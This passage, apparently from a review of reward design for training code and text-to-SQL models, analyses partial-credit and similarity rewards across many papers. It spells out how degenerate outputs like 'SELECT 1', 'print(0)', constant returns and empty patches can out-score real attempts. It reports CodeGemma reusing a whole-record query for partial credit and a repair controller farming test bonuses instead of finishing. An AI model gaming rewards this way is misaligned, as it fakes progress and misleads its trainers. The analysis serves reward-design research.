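The most informative comparison is between two rewards that match tree nodes by the same general method. One uses syntax trees of the queries as written, and the other uses trees of the queries in Calcite's standard form. Adding the syntax-tree reward to an execution reward lowered accuracy by 1.84 points, while adding the Calcite reward raised it by 2.28. Weng and colleagues think syntax-tree matching penalises queries that are equivalent but look different, and these results fit that explanation. There is only one figure per reward, though, so the exact sizes of the gaps are somewhat uncertain.

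The graph network's lead over execution is less certain. It was 0.65 points for this model and 0.13 for a 6.7-billion-parameter one, and with both models the network was slightly behind on BIRD alone. Weng and colleagues attribute this to its training pairs, which all came from Spider. With Qwen2.5-Coder models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, trained with GRPO, the network was ahead on both datasets by 0.45 to 2.13 points. A cautious reading is that it did about as well as execution in a small fraction of the time.

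A policy could in principle exploit a fixed network by learning to write wrong queries that the network rates highly. Weng and colleagues have some evidence that this didn't happen. Throughout training, they measured the probability that the network scored a query that returned the right result when executed above one that returned the wrong result. This probability stayed between 0.976 and 0.989. For a much larger language-model judge, it started at 0.82 and ended below 0.79.

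They also tried rewarding parts of a query. SQL lets a writer build a long query from named subqueries, and each time the policy finished one, it received a reward equal to the share of the reference tree that its subqueries had covered so far. Each reference node counts only once, so repetition earns nothing, but a subquery that the final query never uses would still earn credit. Average accuracy rose from 41.90 to 45.32, mostly because of warm-up examples that taught the model to write queries in this style. The warm-up alone raised accuracy to 44.49, and the reward added the other 0.83 points.

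### Repairing software without running it

Scoring similarity is easiest to justify when the code can't be run. To test a change to a real software project, a training program has to install the right version of the project and its dependencies, then run the project's tests for every rollout. Public repositories contain millions of past bug fixes, but few come with an environment already set up for this. Every fix does come with a reference answer, which is the patch (the set of edits) that the developers accepted.

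Wei, Duchenne and colleagues at Meta (2025) used this kind of reward in *SWE-RL*. They collected about 11 million pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, and selected ones that fixed a reported bug. The policy, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, received the bug report and the relevant files and wrote a patch. A badly formatted answer scored −1. Any other answer received a score between 0 and 1 for its text similarity to the developers' patch, computed with the same Python tool as the last row of the worked example. Comparing the text is cruder than comparing syntax trees, but it covers only the edits, so the unchanged bulk of the file doesn't inflate the score.

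Training with this reward clearly improved the model. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports with tests, the trained model fixed 34.8% of the bugs when given the right files and one attempt. The original model fixed 5.4%, but it formatted only 12.2% of its answers correctly, so part of the improvement is formatting. A model trained to imitate worked solutions is a fairer comparison because it formatted its answers as well as the reward-trained model, and it fixed 29.6%. The headline result of 41.0% came from a larger procedure that generated 500 patches per bug and ran tests to choose among them.

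Wei and colleagues then replaced the similarity score with an exact-match reward, which gave 1 for a patch identical to the developers' and 0 for any other well-formed patch. The exact-match model learned the format about as well as the similarity-trained model but was worse at repairs. Its average reward was close to zero at the end of training, because real patches vary too much for the policy to reproduce one character for character. Since nearly all well-formed attempts scored zero, formatting was almost the only source of reward differences that GRPO could use.

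This is good evidence that a dense reward works better than one the policy almost never earns. It is weak evidence about how a similarity reward compares with running tests, because exact match requires identical text. A test suite would have accepted every correct patch, including ones that look nothing like the developers', so the policy would have earned a reward more often. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage the policy from exploring equivalent fixes, and they name running the code as a next step.

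Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, compared text similarity with a language model's judgement as ways to score patches. They avoided running tests because managing large numbers of isolated test environments had limited earlier projects to around 10,000 training tasks. Their preferred reward is the probability that a 72-billion-parameter model assigns to "yes" when asked, yes or no, whether the policy's patch means the same as the developers' patch. An exact copy earns 1, a patch that can't be parsed earns −1, and a patch that leaves the code unchanged earns 0. Without the last rule, the policy could earn reward by changing nothing, since buggy code usually resembles its own repair.

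The comparison covers 14-billion-parameter models trained with each kind of similarity reward, and with a variant of each reward that set every score below 0.5 to zero. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified bugs each model fixed, averaged over four attempts per bug.

| Reward | Given the right files | Given files found by search |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 41.7 | 38.8 |
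| Text similarity | 42.6 | 41.2 |
| Text similarity, below 0.5 set to zero | 42.8 | 41.6 |
| Model's judgement | 43.0 | 42.3 |
| Model's judgement, below 0.5 set to zero | 42.9 | 42.1 |

Removing the low scores helped when the reward was text similarity and slightly hurt when it was the model's judgement. Wang and colleagues conclude that text similarity below 0.5 is an unreliable guide for training, while the model's low scores are still informative. That makes sense, since a patch that shares little text with the reference could be a different correct fix or complete nonsense. But the improvements from removing low scores are 0.2 and 0.4 points, or one to two bugs out of 500, and there is no sign that they repeated the training runs.

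The threshold also addresses a weak signal, not the penalty on correct alternatives. In the worked example, it would reduce the formula's text similarity from 0.40 to zero but leave the program with the minus sign at 0.99. The model's judgement could in principle fix this if it identified the two algorithms as equivalent and detected the wrong operator.

In *SeCuRepair*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) doubted that a language model could reliably judge repairs of security flaws, citing evidence that such models struggle to tell vulnerable code from its repaired version. Their training data consisted of C and C++ functions, for which builds and tests were not available on a large scale. As the reward, they averaged four measures of similarity to the human fix: BLEU, subtrees, data flow and control flow (the order in which statements can run). Replacing a reward of BLEU alone with this average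 raised the model's CodeBLEU score by 7.7%.

A higher CodeBLEU score is poor evidence that the reward works, because CodeBLEU consists of word overlap, subtrees and data flow. A policy that learned to resemble the reference without fixing anything would also score higher. Yang and colleagues therefore also had four experts rate 309 cases from 1 to 5. The experts gave at least a 3 to 58% of the model's patches, against 50% for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Only 31 of the 309 patches got a 5. The ratings still measured similarity in meaning to the human fix, but people are better than a formula at recognising a different fix that does the same job.

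Like other forms of partial credit, a similarity score can distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt, even when tests exist. Evtikhiev and Sokolov give the example of two failed attempts to remove empty entries from a Python dictionary. One filters the entries in roughly the right way but has a stray bracket, and the other just lists all the values.

### Similarity and execution compared

In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) made the comparison that the patch experiments lack. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO on 1,438 hard Python problems, using one reward at a time. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder, write code from left to right, like most language models. The other two, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, are diffusion models, which start from a fully masked answer and fill it in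 over many steps.

The similarity reward weighted shared word sequences at 0.3 and syntax-tree similarity at 0.7. It compared the trees by their depth and their counts of node types and parent-child pairs. The execution reward was the share of tests passed. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a static-checking reward, which was the attempt's score from Pylint, a program that looks for likely errors and poor style without running the code. The other two were a format reward for code that the scorer could extract from the answer and a syntax reward for code that it could parse.

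HumanEval and MBPP+ consist of short Python problems, while LiveCodeBench has newer and harder ones. The figures are the share of problems solved on the first attempt.

| Model and benchmark | Before | Similarity | Static checking | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, HumanEval | 0.884 | 0.866 | 0.854 | 0.915 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, MBPP+ | 0.709 | 0.709 | 0.698 | 0.720 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 0.297 | 0.280 | 0.300 | 0.291 |
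| Seed-Coder, HumanEval | 0.848 | 0.841 | 0.854 | 0.848 |
| Seed-Coder, MBPP+ | 0.712 | 0.730 | 0.709 | 0.709 |
| Seed-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 0.334 | 0.336 | 0.337 | 0.336 |
| DiffuCoder, HumanEval | 0.652 | 0.689 | 0.677 | 0.591 |
| DiffuCoder, MBPP+ | 0.590 | 0.577 | 0.608 | 0.627 |
| DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | 0.134 | 0.071 | 0.155 | 0.123 |
| Dream-Coder, HumanEval | 0.701 | 0.640 | 0.738 | 0.683 |
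| Dream-Coder, MBPP+ | 0.656 | 0.669 | 0.667 | 0.669 |
| Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 0.174 | 0.188 | 0.189 | 0.199 |

Similarity did worst of the three overall, but not by a wide margin. Ouyang and colleagues also tested on MBPP and on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, for a total of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Similarity improved on the untrained model in 9 of them, execution in 12 and static checking in 15. Similarity was the best of all five rewards for Seed-Coder on MBPP+ and for DiffuCoder on HumanEval.

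Many of these differences are small. HumanEval has 164 problems, so Qwen2.5-Coder's drop from 0.884 to 0.866 means it solved three fewer, and its rise from 0.884 to 0.915 under execution means it solved five more. Ouyang and colleagues used a single random seed, and a second run could easily reverse changes of that size.

DiffuCoder's fall on LiveCodeBench from 0.134 to 0.071 is too large to dismiss in this way, but it may not be gaming. It would meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition on that benchmark if similarity correlated with correct code before training. However, the same model improved on HumanEval, and the benchmark results don't show whether it had found a trick for raising the similarity score. It may have become worse at problems unlike the ones it trained on, as Ouyang and colleagues suspect. DiffuCoder was also fragile in general. Its LiveCodeBench score fell even lower, to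 0.065, when it was trained on the sum of the other four rewards, with no similarity term.

After training on similarity, Qwen2.5-Coder scored 0.909 on HumanEval when the training problems were easy, 0.890 when they were of medium difficulty and 0.866 when they were hard. This suggests that similarity is a weak training signal, at least for this model. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that on hard problems, an attempt that looks like the reference is more likely to be wrong anyway. If so, similarity is least informative on the problems where sparse rewards make designers want it most. However, DiffuCoder's HumanEval scores rose from 0.598 with easy training problems to 0.689 with hard ones.

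Static checking did well without a reference answer, so it can't penalise an unusual algorithm for differing from one, but it can still reward tidy code that does the wrong thing. Running the tests roughly doubled training time for the two left-to-right models, while static checking and similarity scoring added little. The left-to-right models also gave shorter answers when rewarded for similarity, probably because the reference solutions were concise.

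Ouyang and colleagues tried combining rewards on two models, which helped one and hurt the other. For Qwen2.5-Coder, adding the similarity reward to the sum of the other four raised the HumanEval score from 0.872 to 0.909, which was still no better than using the execution reward alone, and lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 0.308 to 0.297. For DiffuCoder, every sum they tried left the HumanEval and LiveCodeBench scores below their starting values. The sum of the format and execution rewards had the lowest HumanEval score, at 0.476.

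Introducing the rewards in stages avoided most of this damage. Training began with the format reward, then added syntax, static checking and execution in turn, moving on once the average reward for the current stage passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, DiffuCoder reached 0.646 on HumanEval and 0.138 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 0.573 and 0.065 when the same four rewards applied from the start. Qwen2.5-Coder reached 0.902 on HumanEval instead of 0.872. None of the schedules included a similarity reward, so these results don't show whether it would help early in training and be harmless once the execution reward was added.

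## Partial credit for running code, passed tests and matching rows

Scoring an attempt by running it avoids the main fault of similarity scores. The one-line formula for adding up 1 to n and the subquery for the Oslo customers would both get full marks, because only their output counts. But an incorrect program can still earn partial credit by running, passing most of its tests or returning some of the right rows, even if it isn't close to a solution. Such a program is often easier to write than a serious attempt.

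### Credit for code that runs

Some reward functions give a little credit for any query that the database can execute, so that the policy first learns to write valid SQL. The easiest way to get this credit is to write `SELECT 1`, which runs on almost any database but doesn't answer the question.

Let c be the credit for running and let a correct query earn 1. Suppose a serious attempt runs with probability q and is correct with probability p. It earns 1 when it is correct and c when it runs but is wrong, so its average reward is

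p + c(q − p)

The useless query always earns c. The serious attempt therefore pays better only if

p > c(1 − q) / (1 − c)

| Credit for running (c) | Attempt runs 50% of the time | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.2 | 12.5% | 5.0% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | never | 20% | 5% |

The percentages are how often the attempt has to be correct. "Never" appears because the threshold there is 50%, and an attempt that runs half the time can't be correct more than half the time. In general, a serious attempt can't score higher on average than the useless query if c is at least as large as q. At c = 0.1, which is the reward Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 gives for a runnable query, the useless query scores higher only on questions that the policy almost never gets right, which are also the questions for which designers add partial credit.

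A penalty for errors makes this worse, because the policy mostly incurs it only when it tries something difficult. If a query that fails to run earns −1 instead of 0, a credit of 0.1 is as hard to beat as a credit of 0.55 would be without the penalty, and an attempt that runs half the time can never beat it on average.

The threshold is based on average rewards, but GRPO compares attempts within a group. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight is `SELECT 1` and the other seven are serious queries that crash. The useless query then has an advantage of 2.65, the same as a lone correct answer would get. This holds for any positive credit c, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. If one of the seven is correct instead, the mean reward is (1 + c)/8, and `SELECT 1` is above it whenever c is more than 1/7. A credit of 0.2 can therefore reinforce the useless query even when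 another attempt has solved the task, but a credit of 0.1 is too small to do so.

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, used much larger credits. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters to write Python programs for competition problems. When they had tested other models on such problems, about a quarter of the failed programs printed nothing, so they rewarded each stage on the way to a correct answer. A program earns 0.2 if it parses, 0.4 if it runs without an error and 0.6 if it prints anything. The last 0.4 depends on the share of tests it passes.

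Under this scheme, `print(0)` earns at least 0.6. The fine-tuned starting model wrote valid Python for 45% of the test prompts. Even if every valid program had been perfect, its average reward would have been 0.45, so it would have earned more by always printing zero. Nothing in the results suggests that the model learned to do this.

The results are inconclusive. The best of three versions raised the share of valid programs from 45% to 60% and passed at least one test on one prompt, up from none. But there were only 20 prompts, and the share of valid programs fell to 15% and 25% in the other two versions.

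In a follow-up that used 100 prompts, Sijwali and Saha (*Scheduled Partial-Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models*) trained a model first on a pass-or-fail reward and then on partial credit. The model wrote valid Python for 63% of prompts and passed at least one test on 9%, though a program can often pass one test by luck. With the pass-or-fail reward alone, it ended up worse than the fine-tuned model, and with partial credit from the start, it wrote valid Python for only 27% of prompts. Partial credit therefore helped only when it followed the pass-or-fail reward, which is a little surprising, since weak models are usually thought to need partial credit most at the beginning.

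### Credit for each test passed

Paying for the share of tests passed looks safer, since a program has to produce some right answers to earn anything. How safe it is depends on the tests. Suppose the task is to find the position, counting from 0, at which a list first repeats an earlier item, or to return −1 if nothing repeats. Eight of the ten tests use short lists with no repeats, and two use long lists with one. This program passes eight tests:

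```python
def first_repeat(items):
    return -1
```

This one passes two:

```python
def first_repeat(items):
    seen = set()
    for i, x in enumerate(items):
        if x in seen:
            return i
        seen.add(x)
```

The second program finds every repeat correctly and lacks only a last line that returns −1, so Python returns None instead. It earns 0.2, while the constant program earns 0.8. If a group contains four copies of each, GRPO gives the constant program an advantage of +1 and the near-solution −1. A pass-or-fail reward would give both programs zero and leave the policy unchanged.

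A program written to solve the problem could also score 0.8 if it fails on two awkward cases, and the reward doesn't distinguish the two programs. If the problem statement shows some of the tests as examples, a program can also pass those tests by listing their inputs with the answers.

A policy that often returns the constant −1 can still learn to write correct solutions. If seven rollouts return −1 and the eighth is fully correct, the correct one has an advantage of 2.65, the same as under a pass-or-fail reward. But the policy may learn to return −1 so reliably that it rarely samples anything else. The constant is also hard to beat on average reward, because it earns 0.8. If serious attempts pass half the tests when they fall short, they have to be fully correct more than 60% of the time to earn more than that.

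Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, argue that most test suites are lopsided in this way. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 7,436 competition problems with an average of 104 tests each. They counted a test as easy if more than 80% of the model's attempts passed it. For 53% of problems in the collection they drew on, more than 90% of the tests were easy before training. The results were similar for two other collections. Tests of medium difficulty also became easy during training.

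Easy tests then dominate the group's average because there are so many of them. If 95% of attempts pass each of 100 easy tests and 20% pass the one hard test, the group's average is 0.94. An attempt that passes the hard test and 90 of the easy ones scores 91/101, or 0.90. The update therefore makes that attempt less likely, even though it passed the test that most attempts fail. Giving hard tests more weight is not enough. Wang and colleagues calculate that the attempt is still below average even when the hard test counts about 4.5 times as much as each easy one.

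Their method, VeRPO, also divides each test's weight by the number of tests of similar difficulty:

weight = e^(−2ρ) / n

Here ρ is the share of attempts in the group that pass the test, and n is a smoothed count of the tests with similar ρ. A hundred easy tests together now count about as much as one would alone. In the example, the attempt that passed the hard test moves from below average to well above average.

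VeRPO would also help with the repeated-item task. Suppose six of eight rollouts return −1 and two are the near-solution.

| Reward | Returns −1 | Near-solution | Group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tests passed | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| VeRPO's weights | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.32 |

The near-solution now has the positive advantage. But if six rollouts were near-solutions and two returned −1, the weights would favour the two that returned −1, because a test counts as hard whenever few attempts in the group pass it, even if passing it doesn't mean a program is closer to correct. A test with a wrong expected answer would also look hard, and the few programs that happened to pass it would get a large reward.

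VeRPO therefore adds a separate reward for passing the whole suite. Wang and colleagues tested each part separately on Codeforces competition problems. The model had up to four tries per problem, with feedback after each. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Partial reward | On its own | With a reward for passing everything |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.68 |
| Share of tests passed | 29.41 | 35.75 |
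| Weighted by difficulty | 35.23 | 35.11 |
| VeRPO's weights | 37.62 | 40.44 |

Standard GRPO scored 31.61 with a pass-or-fail reward. It scored lower when the reward was only the share of tests passed, even though that reward gave far more groups a usable signal. This is good evidence that a denser reward is not automatically better. Wang and colleagues do not report that the model learned to return constants, and the lower score is not evidence that it did.

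VeRPO scored 8.83 points higher than standard GRPO in the headline comparison, and partial credit accounts for 5.76 of those points. VeRPO without partial credit still beat GRPO by 3.07 points, probably because of other changes such as a small discount for each extra try. On the easier benchmarks, partial credit added between about 1 and 2.5 points. A 4-billion-parameter model scored an average of 3.5 points higher with VeRPO than with GRPO across four benchmarks.

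### Credit for not breaking anything

Repairing existing software involves two kinds of test. Some fail because of the bug and should pass afterwards, while others pass already and should keep passing. Xiao, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Socratic-SWE*, reward both. Their agent practises on bugs that another copy of the model has planted in real projects, and it earns

0.5 × (1 if every test passes, otherwise 0) + 0.3 × (share of failing tests repaired) + 0.2 × (share of passing tests that still pass)

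An empty patch earns 0.2 because it breaks no passing tests, even though it repairs nothing. A serious attempt that also repairs nothing but breaks one of 20 passing tests earns 0.19. These scores follow from the formula, and Xiao and colleagues do not report that their agent submitted empty patches.

Whether the 0.2 affects training depends on the other attempts in the group. Xiao and colleagues compute a separate advantage for each of the three terms and add them up. If no attempt breaks a test, every attempt gets the same last term, which then contributes nothing to the advantage. But suppose a group of eight contains one complete repair, one empty patch and six failed repairs that each break one test. The empty patch gets −0.38 on each of the first two terms and +1.73 on the third, for a total of +0.98. The update therefore makes empty patches more likely, even though another attempt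 fixed the bug.

Adding the terms first and computing one advantage from the sum would give the empty patch an advantage of about −0.35. The result differs because dividing each term by its own standard deviation cancels the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so avoiding damage counts as much as a complete repair.

The separate advantages seem to have helped overall. Replacing them with ordinary GRPO lowered the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 50.4% to 48.6%. The full system improved from 42.6% to 50.4% on that benchmark, and from 17.2% to 22.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems. Much of this improvement came from how it generates practice tasks, and there is no clean comparison with a pass-or-fail reward on the same tasks, so the contribution of partial credit is unknown.

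A designer could remove the unearned 0.2 by subtracting the untouched code's score. *Nemotron-Cascade* used a related fix when scoring patches by text similarity, giving zero to any patch that left the code unchanged.

### Credit for matching rows

A query returns a table, which a reward function can compare with the table that the reference query returns. Papicchio, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Think2SQL*, use three scores:

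- Cell precision = cells in both tables / cells in the attempt's table
- Cell recall = cells in both tables / cells in the reference table
- Row-count score = the smaller number of rows / the larger number of rows

Suppose the Oslo database has 100 customers, five of them in Oslo, and the question asks for the ids of those five. One attempt finds four of them. Another is `SELECT * FROM customers`, which returns every id and every city, 200 cells in all. A third misspells the city and returns nothing.

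| Attempt | Recall | Precision | Row count | Average of the three | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of the five ids | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| The whole table | 1.00 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.001 |
| No rows | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Scoring by recall alone ranks returning the whole table first, because extra rows never lower recall, just as padding never lowers keyword recall. Its precision and row-count scores are low, but averaging them with recall still gives 0.36, because full recall contributes a third of the maximum score. Multiplying the three scores instead gives a result close to zero.

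When the answer is a single number, these scores can also fail to distinguish a nearly correct query from a useless one. The earlier query needs only the word DISTINCT to be correct, but it returns one wrong number, so its precision and recall are zero and its row-count score is 1. `SELECT 1` gets the same scores unless the right answer is 1.

In *Reinforcing Code Generation*, Kulkarni and Srikumar (2025) saw a model exploit this kind of score. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, SQLCoder and CodeGemma, on questions about athletes and medals. A query that failed to run got −100 points, and one that ran got 1. Overlap with the right answer added as many as 100 points, and an exact match added another 1,000.

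CodeGemma was asked in which city the badminton player Shevon Jemie Lai had won the most medals. It wrote a query that returned every column of every medal record for her. The results included the city, and the query earned 101 points, so the overlap score can't have deducted anything for the extra data. The model then learned to reuse the query with a different athlete's name each time.

A correct answer earned 1,101 points, and partial credit earned 101. Kulkarni and Srikumar sampled only two attempts per question, and when two attempts earn different rewards, the GRPO formula always gives the higher-scoring one +1 and the other −1. Beating a useless query by 100 points therefore counted as much as beating it by 1,100, and the extra reward for a correct answer made no difference on questions where neither attempt was right.

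CodeGemma's accuracy hardly changed, from 49.5% to 49.7%, while the share of its queries that failed to run fell from 11.1% to 4.5%. SQLCoder did not learn the trick, and under the same reward its accuracy rose from 31.5% to 49.8%, close to that of a version ten times its size. No run rewarded only exact matches, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from partial credit.

### Think2SQL and the size of the model

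Papicchio and colleagues did make that comparison, and on a fairly large scale. They trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on BIRD, using a variant of GRPO with 16 attempts per question, and compared three rewards:

- The binary reward gives 0.95 for the right result and 0.05 for following the required format.
- The dense reward gives the 0.95 in proportion to a combination of the three table scores, plus the same 0.05 for format.
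- The dense reward with a floor gives 0 to a query that doesn't run, 0.1 to a well-formatted query that runs but matches little or nothing, and the combined table score to anything better. It has no separate format bonus.

Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model answered 49.0% of BIRD's development questions correctly. The binary reward raised this to 54.5%, the dense reward to 55.8% and the dense reward with a floor to 59.6%. The last of these is 5.1 points better than the binary reward. It also beat the rewards from two other text-to-SQL systems, Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 and SQL-R1, which took the same model to 56.3% and 57.0%. (Papicchio and colleagues count duplicate rows as errors, which BIRD's usual measure does not, so these figures look low next to those for *Reasoning-SQL*.)

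The improvement carried over to other databases. On a weighted average of BIRD, Spider, three altered versions of Spider and a set of hospital questions, the binary reward scored 64.5%, the dense reward 68.5% and the dense reward with a floor 68.7%. The denser signal accounts for 4.0 of the 4.2 points gained on this average, but only 1.3 of the 5.1 points gained on BIRD alone, where the rest came from adding the floor and dropping the format bonus.

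Papicchio and colleagues repeated the experiment with different ways of scaling the advantage. Group scaling is the usual GRPO formula. Batch scaling divides by the standard deviation over the whole training batch. With no scaling, the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean reward. The table gives accuracy on BIRD.

| Model and scaling | Binary | Dense | Dense with floor |
|---|---|---|---|
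| 4 billion, group | 54.5 | 55.8 | 59.6 |
| 4 billion, batch | 58.2 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| 4 billion, none | 57.2 | 58.0 | 56.2 |
| 8 billion, group | 55.5 | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| 8 billion, batch | 58.8 | 56.0 | 56.8 |
| 8 billion, none | 57.0 | 55.3 | 55.2 |
| 14 billion, group | 61.1 | 61.3 | 58.8 |
| 14 billion, batch | 61.4 | 61.5 | 61.0 |
| 14 billion, none | 60.9 | 59.4 | 59.9 |

Which reward works better depends on the size of the model. Averaged over the three kinds of scaling, the dense reward with a floor scores 1.2 points higher than the binary reward at 4 billion parameters, but 0.5 lower at 8 billion and 1.2 lower at 14 billion. Papicchio and colleagues recommend this dense reward for the smallest model and the binary reward for the other two. The 4-billion-parameter model's 59.6% is nonetheless higher than anything the 8-billion-parameter model achieved.

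The scaling matters about as much. With batch scaling, the binary reward beat both dense rewards on the smallest model too. The format bonus may be one reason it did poorly under group scaling. When all 16 attempts return the wrong rows, their rewards differ only by the 0.05 format bonus, and dividing by the group's standard deviation turns that difference into a full-sized advantage. Batch scaling keeps it small. If this is right, the 5.1-point gap reflects the badly scaled bonus as much as the value of partial credit.

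Papicchio and colleagues suggest that the floor hurts large models because they are capable enough to exploit it. It would be odd if the models did so with useless queries, since the 14-billion-parameter model was right 55% of the time before training, far above any threshold for c = 0.1. The researchers give no examples of such gaming. A simpler explanation is that a model that often produces correct queries already gets a usable signal from the binary reward, so partial credit has less to add and can still mislead. They also used only one training seed for each combination, so differences of a point between neighbouring cells may be noise.

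### SQL-ASTRA and matching columns

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SQL-ASTRA*, score a wrong result by its columns. They reduce each column to the set of values in it and count the reference columns whose set exactly equals that of some column in the attempt. If M columns match, the reference has G columns and the attempt has A, the reward is

0.8 × M² / (G × A)

This is column recall (M/G) times column precision (M/A), scaled so that only an exact result can earn more than 0.8. The cap is needed because a query can get every column right but pair the values wrongly.

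The score is hard to game by returning too much. In the Oslo example, `SELECT * FROM customers` earns nothing, since a column of 100 ids isn't the same set as a column of five. But a query that returns too little can still earn partial credit. If the question asks for the id and city of every customer in Oslo, `SELECT 'Oslo'` returns a single column that matches the city column exactly and earns 0.4 without reading any table. By the earlier formula, a serious attempt that runs half the time would have to be right a third of the time to do better. This too is deduced from the formula, and Li and colleagues did not observe it.

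*SQL-ASTRA* reports a gain of about 5% on BIRD over GRPO with a binary reward, from 58.5% to 64.2%, but the two systems differ in more than partial credit. The better one can also run up to three queries and revise its answer, and it gets a further reward for improving from one query to the next. The paper includes results with and without each part for the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Set-up | BIRD, binary | BIRD, column score | Spider, binary | Spider, column score |
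|---|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 58.5 | 59.4 | 79.2 | 79.3 |
| Several queries | 61.1 | 62.5 | 80.7 | 81.1 |
| Several queries, with reward for improvement | 63.6 | 64.2 | 81.4 | 82.9 |

The column score added 0.9, 1.4 and 0.6 points on BIRD, or about 9 to 21 questions. It helped in all six comparisons, so the benefit is probably real, but most of the 5.7 points came from the extra queries and the reward for improvement. The column score also had limited scope. Before training, the model got 52.5% of the questions wrong, but by Li and colleagues' count, only 13.7% of the data were wrong answers that would earn partial credit.

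The reward for improvement is proportional to how much the column score rises from one query to the next. The design penalizes a fall at 1.5 times that rate, so that an agent loses reward overall if it spoils a query and then repairs it. When Li and colleagues made the two rates equal, an agent could do this with no net loss. The model fell into repetitive loops, and its accuracy on BIRD dropped from 64.2% to 60.1%, lower than with no reward for improvement.

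## Rewarding useful-looking steps in multi-step agents

An agent that repairs software or explores an unfamiliar database may take dozens of turns before it submits anything that a program can check. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) adds rewards for intermediate milestones because of this delay. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) also argues for crediting parts of an attempt, since GRPO otherwise applies one final score to every token. Designers can usually list steps that good attempts contain, such as running the tests, looking up a table's columns or calling a search tool. Rewarding these steps is easy because a program can detect a tool call without judging whether it was useful.

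An agent rewarded for useful-looking steps can take steps that serve no purpose, and it can often repeat them for more reward. The problem is older than language-model agents. Yang and colleagues recall a boat-racing game in which the agent circled a small area collecting the same items and never finished the race. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) retells another case, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls this kind of failure in search agents "tool-call hacking".

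Step rewards can still teach things that a final reward cannot. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a particular film quotation and rewarded only the exact words. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps, then learned to produce it reliably, while one that started at about 0.5% never learned to. They also found that a dense and correct reward could teach behaviour that the model almost never showed at first. For a competition mathematics problem, their dense reward gave credit for each of five valid parts of the solution. But they designed it for that one problem, so it was much easier to get right than a reward for thousands of different repairs.

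### A code-repair agent that stopped finishing

A 2026 student course report from Stanford shows, on a small scale, how step rewards can go wrong. The students trained a controller with about 7,000 parameters to direct a 7-billion-parameter code model, which they left unchanged. At each step, the controller received 30 numbers describing the state of the repair, such as how many tests were failing, and chose one of eight actions: make a small edit, restructure the code, write a test, critique the code, revise it, inspect it, run the tests or end the episode. Episodes also ended automatically after 20 steps.

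The sparse reward was 1 if the controller ended the episode with all visible tests passing, and 0 otherwise. A second version subtracted a penalty for tokens and test runs. The third reward added eight terms to the sparse one to encourage careful checking.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| First test run after an edit | +0.02 |
| Each reduction of one in the number of failing tests | +0.05 |
| New valid test | +0.05 |
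| New test that catches an existing bug | +0.10 |
| Ending the episode without testing | −0.05 |
| Repeating an action | −0.02 |
| Syntax error | −0.05 |
| Writing redundant tests | −0.02 |

With the eight terms, all five training runs ended with zero passes on 29 held-out problems. The typical pass rate was 74% with the sparse reward and 78% with the cost-aware reward. The controller trained on the eight terms ran tests far more often than the cost-aware controller (31% of steps instead of 8%) and rarely ended the episode (4% instead of 19%). Its episodes lasted 14.5 steps on average instead of 5.2. Four of the five runs had at first passed 80% to 90% of a smaller set of held-out problems before they collapsed.

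The sizes of the bonuses help explain this. Ten new tests that each caught a bug would earn at least 1, as much as a finished repair. In principle, the controller could have earned both by writing tests for most of the episode and leaving just enough steps to repair the code and end the episode, so the reward encouraged delaying the repair more than failing to finish it. But a controller that keeps delaying rarely tries to end an episode, so it rarely receives the final reward that would teach it to stop.

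The score of zero may overstate the damage. During training, the controller sampled actions according to their probabilities, but in the final evaluation it always took the most likely one. If ending the episode was never the most likely action, the controller would have submitted nothing, even when the code was already fixed.

The students had closed one loophole before these runs. Every test run after an edit originally earned 0.02, and they changed the rule to reward only the first run after each edit. All five runs still collapsed, which the students blamed on the other bonuses. The episodes fit that explanation, since they consisted largely of writing and running tests. Most of the test runs probably earned nothing by then, but alternating them with new tests avoided the penalty for repeating an action. The reward table also has a loophole that the controller doesn't seem to have used.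 It rewards a fall in the number of failing tests but doesn't penalize a rise, so breaking the code and then repairing it would earn a net reward.

This is weak evidence about large models. The students tested only one set of terms, didn't remove them one at a time, and trained each controller for only about 4,000 steps. The code model alone solved 79% of the problems in a single attempt, so even a perfect controller could have added little. The students expect larger controllers to find the same loopholes but didn't train any.

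### Repeated commands in a larger agent

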